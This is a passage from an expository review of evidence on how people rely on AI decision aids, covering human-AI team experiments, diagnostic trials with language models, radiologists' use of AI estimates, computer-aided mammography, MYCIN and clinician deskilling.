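Someone with average trust in "AI" in general would expect about 84% of the answers to be right. That is 13 percentage points too high for model A and 13 too low for model D, so this person would over-rely on A and under-rely on D. When models differ this much, experience with one is a poor guide to another, and employees may not notice when their firm changes supplier.

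A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also doesn't show whether a model labels its guesses as guesses. A bank choosing between models would need to know how many questions each one answers correctly and how clearly it indicates uncertainty, preferably when tested on the bank's own kind of work.

### Which remedies improve discrimination

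Three of the experiments can be used to compare how often people followed right and wrong advice. The comparisons here are between cognitive forcing and immediate explanations, between the diagnostic formats and a bare diagnosis, and between the uncertainty displays and no display.

| Remedy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | about 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% |
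| Step-by-step reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | 81–90% → 91–94% | 25–31% → 30% |
| List of five diagnoses (Spitzer and colleagues) | 81–90% → 75–88% | 25–31% → 63–80% |
| Shaded words (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 89% | 52% → 57% |
| One score for the whole answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | 83% → 77% | 52% → 55% |

Forcing widened the gap most but barely changed overall accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning widened it a little because people accepted right advice more often. The shaded words simply raised agreement, and the list of diagnoses made people much worse at telling right advice from wrong. The apparent harm from a single uncertainty score could be due to chance.

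Raees and Papangelis's review similarly lists cognitive forcing as helping people rely on AI appropriately. It finds no effect from displaying uncertainty or from explanations based on examples or on the factors behind a prediction. But it cites only one to three studies for each of these, and the maze experiments show that explanations can work when they make errors easy to see. Displaying uncertainty is also more useful than the review suggests if the AI's confidence does distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

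A bank could combine the two approaches by making officers think first only where the software is unsure. In the loan example, half of the low-confidence recommendations are wrong. If forcing had the same effects as in the meal experiment, it would raise officers' accuracy on those files by about 7 percentage points. On the high-confidence files, where only 10% of the recommendations are wrong, it would lower accuracy by 2 to 3 points, so the bank should show officers that advice immediately.

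## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

The bank also needs to know whether its officers improve on the software's decisions. To find out, it has to measure how well the officers decide alone, how well the software decides alone, and how well the officers decide with the software's advice, using similar applications each time. Researchers call these conditions the arms of an experiment, and many experiments leave out the software-only arm.

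### What the third arm adds

An experiment can't show whether distrust was a mistake unless it also tests the AI alone. Suppose the officers get 70% of decisions right alone and 75% with the software's advice. If the software alone gets 72%, the officers and software do better together than either does alone. If the software alone gets 90%, the officers would have done far better by accepting every recommendation, so their reluctance made the bank's decisions less accurate. If it gets 60%, they had good reason to be reluctant.

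In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI that was right 73% of the time. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. An experiment that compared only people alone and people with AI would make the AI seem more helpful on the hotel reviews, where accuracy rose by 14 points, than on the birds, where it rose by 9. But on the hotel reviews, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone.

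Comparing people with and without AI is still useful where law or ethics rules out full automation, because the bank only needs to know whether the tool helps its officers.

### The average result

The hotel and bird figures come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), in which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment was published between January 2020 and June 2023 and tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers compared the results using Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples.

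On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), which is called augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse on average than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23), so there was no synergy.

When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that people may mostly stick to their own answers, which loses little when they are the stronger partner but gives up most of the AI's advantage when they are the weaker one. This could produce the same split even if people judged advice equally well in both situations.

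Pairs also lost accuracy when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). They did slightly better on creative tasks such as writing, but that gain could have been due to chance. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

Most of those experiments predate modern language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI and is updated automatically as new papers appear. AI agents searched 15,495 records, selected 420 papers and extracted 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than the better of the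 two alone (g = −0.35). Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the difference to −0.20, so these figures are weak evidence that people with AI have done worse since the earlier analysis.

AI helped people more when it performed better than they did. Augmentation and synergy were both greater when people and AI divided the work. Augmentation was greater when the AI explained its answers, but the 2024 analysis found no such effect, and experiments that varied only the explanation have mostly been disappointing. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one characteristic often share others.

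The averages are also a poor guide to any particular workplace. More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments, which used different people, tasks and AI systems. The automated coding is another source of error, since a paper that the screening agent wrongly rejects never enters the analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on another developer's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong averages or sample sizes in another 30 papers. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, it also lags behind the models now in use.

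### Doctors working with language models

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' whole reasoning, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Sánchez points out that the margin of error rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

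GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and it scored an estimated 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. That estimate is rough because it rests on three runs of the model through six cases, and the true gap could plausibly be from 2 to 30 points.

All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the model, but they may have rejected its good suggestions or asked poor questions. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 before testing it alone, while the physicians had no training in writing such instructions. Some of the 16 points may therefore reflect the researchers' skill with the model.

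*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a more structured way of working, with the same cases and scoring. A customised GPT-4 assessed each case, compared its view with the physician's and pointed out where they disagreed. Physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 85%. Those who answered before seeing it scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. The paper gives the score for the AI alone as 87% in one place and 90% in another, and neither group's final score differed significantly from it.

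The structured process gave physicians roughly half or more of the AI's advantage, but no synergy. Physicians who saw the AI's view first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who decided first, which suggests that deciding first can make good advice harder to accept. The AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced it anyway, which would make it less useful as a check on the physician's opinion.

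General distrust is unlikely to have held these physicians back. Even before the session, 91% said they were open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning, and afterwards 99% did. (They had volunteered for a study of AI, so other physicians may be less willing.)

Training may matter more. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial of physicians in Pakistan who had all already learned how to use language models. It reports that those with GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those with conventional resources, a far larger gain than the two points in the American trial. But because everyone had the training, the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from it. The model was also newer than the one in the American trial.

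The kind of task may also matter. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on managing patients, which involves weighing risks and choosing tests and treatments. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

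Written cases leave out the conversation with the patient. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, an AI listened and suggested diagnoses and questions. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The gain for the doctor's first choice was smaller and could have been due to chance. Doctors working without the AI could not look anything up, which makes the AI's benefit look larger, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI.

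People working with AI do sometimes outperform both people alone and AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each diagnosed three written cases. Those with ChatGPT-4o chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, more often than students without it or the model alone. But because there were only three cases, a single case that happened to suit the students could account for much of their lead over the model.

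| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 92% | 76% |
| Diagnosis with a structured process (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% |
| Rheumatology cases (students) | 32.4% | below 77.5% | 77.5% |

The medical evidence is just as mixed when it includes older kinds of AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies. Experienced clinicians seemed to gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, but not in every study. Clinicians' existing attitudes to AI influenced whether they accepted its advice, so trust plays a part. Explanations could raise trust but also lead clinicians to accept wrong recommendations. Jackson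 and colleagues therefore want researchers to aim for calibrated trust, not simply more trust.

### Why radiologists gained nothing

Most of these trials show how well people did but not how they combined the AI's assessment with their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability that chest X-rays showed various conditions. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI had only the X-ray image.

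The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. When radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they could make good use of information the AI lacked.

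Gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others in the average. The AI's estimates improved radiologists' assessments when they gave a condition a very low probability, but made them worse when the probability was intermediate. The estimates also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the assessments of those who were already confident that nothing was wrong. Extra evidence would never make someone who combined it correctly do worse on average, so the radiologists must have been combining it badly.

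Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes. Their model of how people update can be simplified to:

`final log-odds = own log-odds + b × log(strength of the AI's evidence)`

The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its estimate would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. A radiologist who gives the AI the right weight has b = 1. The radiologists' b was below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight. This mistake alone would not make their judgments worse than having no AI, because they would still adjust them in the right direction, but not far enough.

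The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. This can make people worse off. Suppose a condition has a 50% probability before the X-ray, and a shadow on the image makes it four times as likely to be present as absent. The radiologist now puts the probability at 80%. If the AI's estimate is also 80% and is based only on the same shadow, the right answer is still 80%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies four by four and gets odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If treatment is worth its risks only above 90%, this patient gets treatment that the evidence does not justify.

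Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, because it would correct the underweighting but make the double-counting worse. The radiologists also did not seem to dislike the tool, since 57 of the 104 who commented on it indicated that it was helpful.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting of AI in a new experiment, and its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they think it is more accurate. Good evidence of an AI's accuracy should therefore reduce under-reliance somewhat, although it would not teach people which part of the AI's evidence they had already counted.

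### When a pair can beat both members

A person and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell which of them is right when they disagree.

The hotel and bird experiments show why the second condition matters. If the errors of people and AI were unrelated, at least one of them would be right on 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People working with the AI came close to that limit on the birds, at 90%, but reached only 69% on the hotel reviews.

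Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive limits on what a person and an AI can achieve when their answers are combined according to how confident each one is. If the two tend too strongly to make the same mistakes, no such method can beat the better member. Below that cut-off, the gain depends on how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The simple formula for the cut-off holds only when both members are little better than chance, so a hospital can't use it to get a reliable number. The limits also don't cover discussion, in which a doctor and an AI might reach an answer that neither had at first.

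*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) compared radiologists of similar accuracy and found that those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that training people to match their confidence to their accuracy would produce the same gain.

When a disease is rare, it can be very valuable for a doctor and an AI to draw on different evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one patient in 1,000 has a disease. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. If only one of them assesses a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent,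 the chance is 83%.

That calculation fails if the doctor and the AI use the same information. In the simulated consultations, the AI also produced suggestions that some doctors never saw. When those suggestions were wrong, these doctors' first diagnosis still matched them 39% of the time. This overlap is unsurprising because the AI received only the answers to questions the doctor had chosen to ask.

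Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. In their model, people know how accurate each source is but count shared evidence twice. When overlap is low, the AI improves their decisions despite this error. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and a stronger one improves them. When overlap is high, help from the AI is never worthwhile, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI gets stronger.

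### When the reviewer lowers accuracy

In a yes-or-no decision, a reviewer improves on the AI only if more than half of the reviewer's changes are right. This gets harder as the AI gets better. Suppose a loan officer is right on 70% of applications, and the officer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If the software is right 80% of the time, the officer is right in 37% of their disagreements. If the software is right 95% of the time, that falls to 11%, and at 99% it is about 2%. To improve on the 99% software, the officer would have to pick out the one disagreement in 43 where it is wrong. If the officer also overruled it in two of the others, the bank would make more mistakes than it would with no reviewer.

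More trust can limit this loss but cannot produce synergy by itself. If officers trusted the software completely, the pair would be exactly as accurate as the software alone, and the bank would be paying for reviews that changed nothing. The evidence on accuracy and cost then favours delegating the decisions to the software. Amin and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model, where the AI alone eventually does best at every level of overlap if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

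Some cases can be delegated to AI and others left to people. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best use of the radiologists' time, they assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. Few went to a radiologist with the AI's help, but many more would have if the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the study, described medicine as "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and the physician Eric Topol have also called for a clear separation of roles.

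People remain valuable where they have information that the AI cannot get. The small-business lender that brought back its loan officers wanted "soft" information about borrowers, and the radiologists benefited from the clinical history. People lose this advantage if the AI gets access to the same information.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth keeping to prevent a few very costly mistakes. Suppose the software errs on 3% of applications and the officer on 5%, at $1,000 per error. Mistakes then cost $30 per application with the software and $50 with the officer. Suppose the software also approves a major fraud once in 2,000 applications, losing $100,000 each time, and the officer would have caught it. These losses add an average of $50 per application, which makes the software the worse choice. A trial with 300 applications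 would have an 86% chance of containing no such fraud, in which case the software would look better.

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, make a related argument that medical AI works reliably on common conditions but fails on rare and atypical ones. For example, software trained on X-rays from patients of mixed ages can fail on children's wrists, where the bones are still growing. They also worry that if AI handles the routine cases, doctors will be left with only the hardest ones and will lose some of the skill that routine practice maintains. Their opinion paper generalizes too broadly about what AI does well, but a high average score could certainly hide failures like these.

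This supports keeping people involved more strongly than it supports having them review everything. A reviewer has to catch the dangerous mistake, but in experiments with planted errors, people often followed the wrong advice. Reviewers may be even less alert when only one file in 2,000 contains such a mistake. Toma and Yusupov suggest software that flags patients who differ greatly from those in the training data. A hospital could send these patients to a doctor who decides without seeing the AI's answer, although the software would still miss unusual cases whose data look ordinary.

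Accountability is harder to weigh against accuracy. Patients may want a doctor who can explain a decision and answer for it, and experiments that score only the answers don't measure this. A hospital could reasonably accept slightly less accurate decisions to have such a doctor.

Results for AI alone can also overstate how well it would perform without people. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, clinicians had examined the patients, ordered the tests and summarised the findings before GPT-4 saw a case. The researchers therefore warn against treating its high score as support for diagnosis without a physician. To delegate the whole decision, a hospital would also need an AI that could question the patient and work out which facts matter.

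## Decision aids in use in medicine

Medicine has some fifty years of evidence on how much capability and trust matter for adoption. In the 1970s, a computer program could choose antibiotics about as well as specialists, but no hospital used it to treat patients. Later software that marks suspicious spots on breast X-rays spread to nearly every American screening facility, although large studies found that it did not make radiologists more accurate.

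### MYCIN and the work of entering data

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, the antibiotic program, to advise doctors on severe infections. A doctor answered questions about the patient, and the program applied about 450 if-then rules that came from specialists.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the computer program MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Five Stanford specialists, two less senior doctors and a medical student prescribed for the same cases. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one set came from a computer. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists and 57.5% for the treatment the patients had actually received.

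The best Stanford specialist scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the test shows the program was about as good as specialists, not better. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, four would have prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four rejected this because they wanted to add a second drug.

MYCIN's developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* why they never tried it on hospital wards. They expected doctors to reject it "for mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance". A doctor would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the computer was busy, a consultation could take up to an hour. Most doctors also seemed satisfied with how they chose antibiotics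 and saw no need for advice. The project was also losing its infection experts and struggling to find money, and the researchers had become more interested in building a new system. They stopped developing MYCIN in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its rules out of date.

MYCIN's developers also discuss distrust and liability. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports a survey in which doctors considered explanations essential in any program that gave them advice. The developers attribute this partly to professional pride and partly to the law, since a doctor who doesn't understand the alternatives may be negligent. But MYCIN could already explain its reasoning. Although its explanations were often hard to follow, a doctor who had to spend half an hour typing would probably have given up before reading them.

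We can't know whether doctors would have distrusted MYCIN, because none had the chance to accept or refuse its advice in routine care. Its successor, ONCOCIN, provides the best evidence that data entry mattered. The Stanford cancer clinic began using ONCOCIN on a limited scale in 1981, in place of a paper form that doctors already had to fill in. Using it took five to seven minutes per visit, and doctors could change its recommendations. However, cancer specialists had helped design it, and it applied written treatment plans the clinic already followed. Doctors therefore had more reason to agree with ONCOCIN than with MYCIN, as well as less work to do.

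### Computer-aided mammography and Medicare

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a radiologist decides whether to investigate them further. Few American radiologists used CAD until Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, raised its payment for mammograms read with it. Most of the figures below come from *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), and the 2016 figure comes from *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*

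| Year | Event | Use of CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves CAD | |
| 2001 | | Under 5% of screening mammograms |
| 2002 | Medicare raises its payment | |
| 2008 | | 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare patients |
| 2012 | | 83% of screening mammograms in a group of regional registries |
| 2016 | | Over 92% of facilities offering digital mammography |

These figures cover different groups, but the increase is far too large for that to explain it. The higher payment was probably the main cause. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes it as a response to a shortage of radiologists trained in mammography, and that shortage might have made CAD more attractive even without the payment. Clinics were also switching from film to digital images, which software can analyse directly.

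Better accuracy can't explain the increase in the use of computer-aided detection (CAD). Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 digital mammograms read with CAD to 130,000 read without it between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and they correctly cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. With CAD, they found slightly more very early, non-invasive tumours but no more invasive cancers.

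Clinics chose whether to use CAD, so those that used it might have differed from the rest in ways that hid a benefit. But 107 of the radiologists worked both with and without CAD, and they caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. This makes a hidden benefit less likely, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. An earlier study by Fenton and colleagues, covering 1998 to 2002, also found that radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

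CAD may still have saved labour. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a British trial with 31,057 women that compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists working without it. According to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, the two arrangements performed similarly. A programme that normally pays two readers could therefore save money with CAD, but a clinic with only one reader gains nothing if CAD doesn't make that reader more accurate.

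CAD could spread without enthusiasm from radiologists. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites research in which they thought more highly of a second reading by a colleague than of a single reading with CAD. By 2015, CAD cost more than $400 million a year. The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* (2015) adapted a commentary in which Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering it, but a year later almost every digital facility had it.

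### Why clinicians dismiss alerts

Radiologists used CAD widely but often rejected its marks. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which they rejected 97.4% of them. Most of the marks were false, so the high rejection rate is not by itself a sign of distrust. By Lehman and colleagues' most optimistic estimate, CAD would find one extra cancer among 1,000 women and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Only five or six of those women would have cancer, so a radiologist who made no mistakes would reject more than 99% of the marks. In the study with the 97.4% rejection rate, radiologists found 19.5% more cancers after CAD was introduced, so they must have acted on some of the correct marks.

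Radiologists who dismiss the software's marks can still be influenced by it, because they may relax when it marks nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite a large experiment in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible abnormalities if CAD had not marked them. Another large experiment found that CAD did not influence radiologists' readings overall, so this effect may be limited to some kinds of abnormality.

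Hospital alerts can be just as unreliable. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false, so doctors would have been right to ignore most of them. The hospitals misplaced their trust when they bought the model. Their clinicians saw alerts for one patient at a time and could not easily work out how often it was wrong.

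Alerts can help when they are more accurate and lead directly to action. Sánchez also describes a trial of software that looks for large blocked arteries in stroke patients' brain scans and alerts the whole treatment team. Among 243 treated patients, the software cut the time before doctors began removing the clot by about 11 minutes. The hospitals introduced group messaging along with the software, so some of the gain may have come from faster communication.

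### AI in breast screening

Newer AI for mammography has much better evidence behind it than CAD had. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI rated each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The AI also gave the radiologists advice on the images.

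| Result | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screening rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The second row shows the trial's latest results, the rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds. This rate is an important check because screening may have missed some of these cancers. It was 12% lower with AI, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed only to show that the rate was not meaningfully higher with AI, and it did.

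MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The panel thinks finding the extra cancers is a real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause harm, so only longer follow-up can show whether patients benefit.

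The reduction in workload did not depend on how much each radiologist trusted the AI. The trial's rules determined which mammograms got a second reader, and the 44% fall in workload implies that only about 12% of mammograms got one. In effect, the programme delegated most second readings to software and kept a radiologist for the first. A low rating from the AI might have made that radiologist less careful, but radiologists caught a larger share of cancers, so the AI's benefits outweighed any such harm.

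Other programmes have kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists did not see the AI's result, but a high score sent the mammogram to a joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This keeps their readings independent but saves no reading time, which is the more pressing concern for many programmes. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, notes that screening is already short of radiologists, while new guidelines recommend inviting more age groups.

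MASAI also shows how evidence can lag behind products. It tested version 1.7 of the Transpara software. In a retrospective comparison, version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7, but was no better on cancers that appeared between screening rounds. The new version is probably at least as good, but a hospital that required a randomised trial of every version would always be using an older one.

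Software does the whole reading in one narrower task, screening people with diabetes for eye damage. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 people in which an AI detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The AI met the FDA's targets without a specialist checking its results. It had to answer only one question from a standard kind of image, so its error rates were much easier to establish than those of a general advisory program like MYCIN.

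### A chatbot that prepares the visit

Language models can also take over the data entry that made MYCIN impractical. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Patients spent about three and a half minutes describing their problem to a chatbot by voice or text. The chatbot then wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, suggested tests and up to three possible diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each.

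Specialists read the chatbot's report in about 15 seconds, much less than the time it saved. Their consultations lasted 3.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used the chatbot. At the end of their shifts, 65% of the 111 specialists said the chatbot was useful for their decisions, and 54% thought it reduced their workload. They also rated its reports much more helpful than the usual ones, but the usual ones contained only the patient's age and sex.

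The researchers found no sign that specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments, and specialists recorded similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments with and without its help. But the researchers had deliberately made copying difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone instead of in the hospital's record system. A hospital that put the report beside an empty notes field might get a different result.

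The specialists' notes matched the chatbot's diagnosis in 67% of cases, disagreed with it in no more than 6%, and contained no diagnosis in the rest. When specialists recorded a diagnosis, it therefore agreed with the chatbot's more than nine times in ten. The specialists may have followed the chatbot, or both may have reached the obvious conclusion from the same symptoms. The specialists did not record an opinion before reading the report, so the trial's data cannot show which happened.

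### Do reviewers keep their skill?

Doctors who get out of practice may become worse at catching an AI's mistakes, even if they remain willing to overrule it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of examinations when software highlighted possible adenomas, compared with 40.4% without it. A second trial found a smaller gain, from 20.3% to 29.1%, and a third found no gain.

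In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after its use had become routine. In the three months before AI was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall of that size.

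Margondai and colleagues summarise several objections to the study. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, which could easily happen if doctors used the AI for some kinds of patient and not others. The researchers also did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. Finally, if doctors had lost skill, the average number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths should have fallen significantly, but neither did.

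The last objection is weaker than it looks, because advanced growths are less common than adenomas in general and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate fall in their detection. The differences between patients are a more serious problem. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some of them and still found lower detection after AI became routine, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. Even if the fall was real, doctors may have been less attentive with the AI switched off rather than less able to see adenomas. In that case, a reminder or a short period of practice might restore their performance.

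The software's benefits could still outweigh a loss of this kind. Suppose detection rises by 14 percentage points when doctors use the AI and falls by 6 points when they don't. Overall detection would then rise if they used it in more than about 30% of examinations. With the smaller gain from the second trial, the threshold would be about 40%. A hospital that used the AI nearly all the time would benefit on average but would be more vulnerable when the system broke down.

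The study also measured how well doctors worked alone and did not test how well they corrected the AI. Research on pilots is more relevant to correcting errors. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A reviewer needs those abilities when software goes wrong. If doctors lose them too, hospitals could schedule regular sessions without AI and track each doctor's results. This would also show whether the Polish finding holds up.

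### Separating distrust from other causes

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is the clearest evidence that a tool can be widely adopted and consulted despite distrust. Radiologists preferred a colleague's second opinion, but clinics ran the software anyway once Medicare paid more for it. Distrust may still have limited how often radiologists acted on the software's marks, but we can't tell from dismissal rates, because radiologists would reject nearly all the marks whether they distrusted every one or correctly recognised the false ones.

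For most other tools, the records don't separate the effect of trust from other causes of adoption. A hospital that adopts AI early may have doctors who are keener to use it, but it may also have more money, better digital records or a worse shortage of staff. Comparing it with a hospital that has no AI would then overstate the importance of trust. The evidence from MYCIN is limited for a different reason, since its developers predicted how doctors would react but never observed their reactions.

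The stroke trial offers a way around part of this problem, because its four hospitals introduced the software in a random order. Researchers could test the suspected obstacles by randomly assigning hospitals to three groups. One would connect an AI tool to its patient records so that doctors didn't have to enter data, another would be paid more for using the tool, and the third would show doctors how accurate it had been on their own patients. If use rose only in the first two groups, distrust probably hadn't been holding doctors back. If it rose in the third, doctors had probably been underestimating the tool.

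## Algorithmic advice in courts, hiring and public offices

Hospital records seldom show whether a doctor was right to dismiss a program's advice. Courts and employers offer better evidence, because they often record which predictions people overruled, and many courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Courts and employers also have longer experience with statistical predictions, going back to the 1920s.

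### Parole tables and clinical judgement

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people paroled from three Illinois prisons. He predicted how each person would do on parole by counting how many of 21 facts about them, such as age, type of crime and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count gave an answer for everyone.

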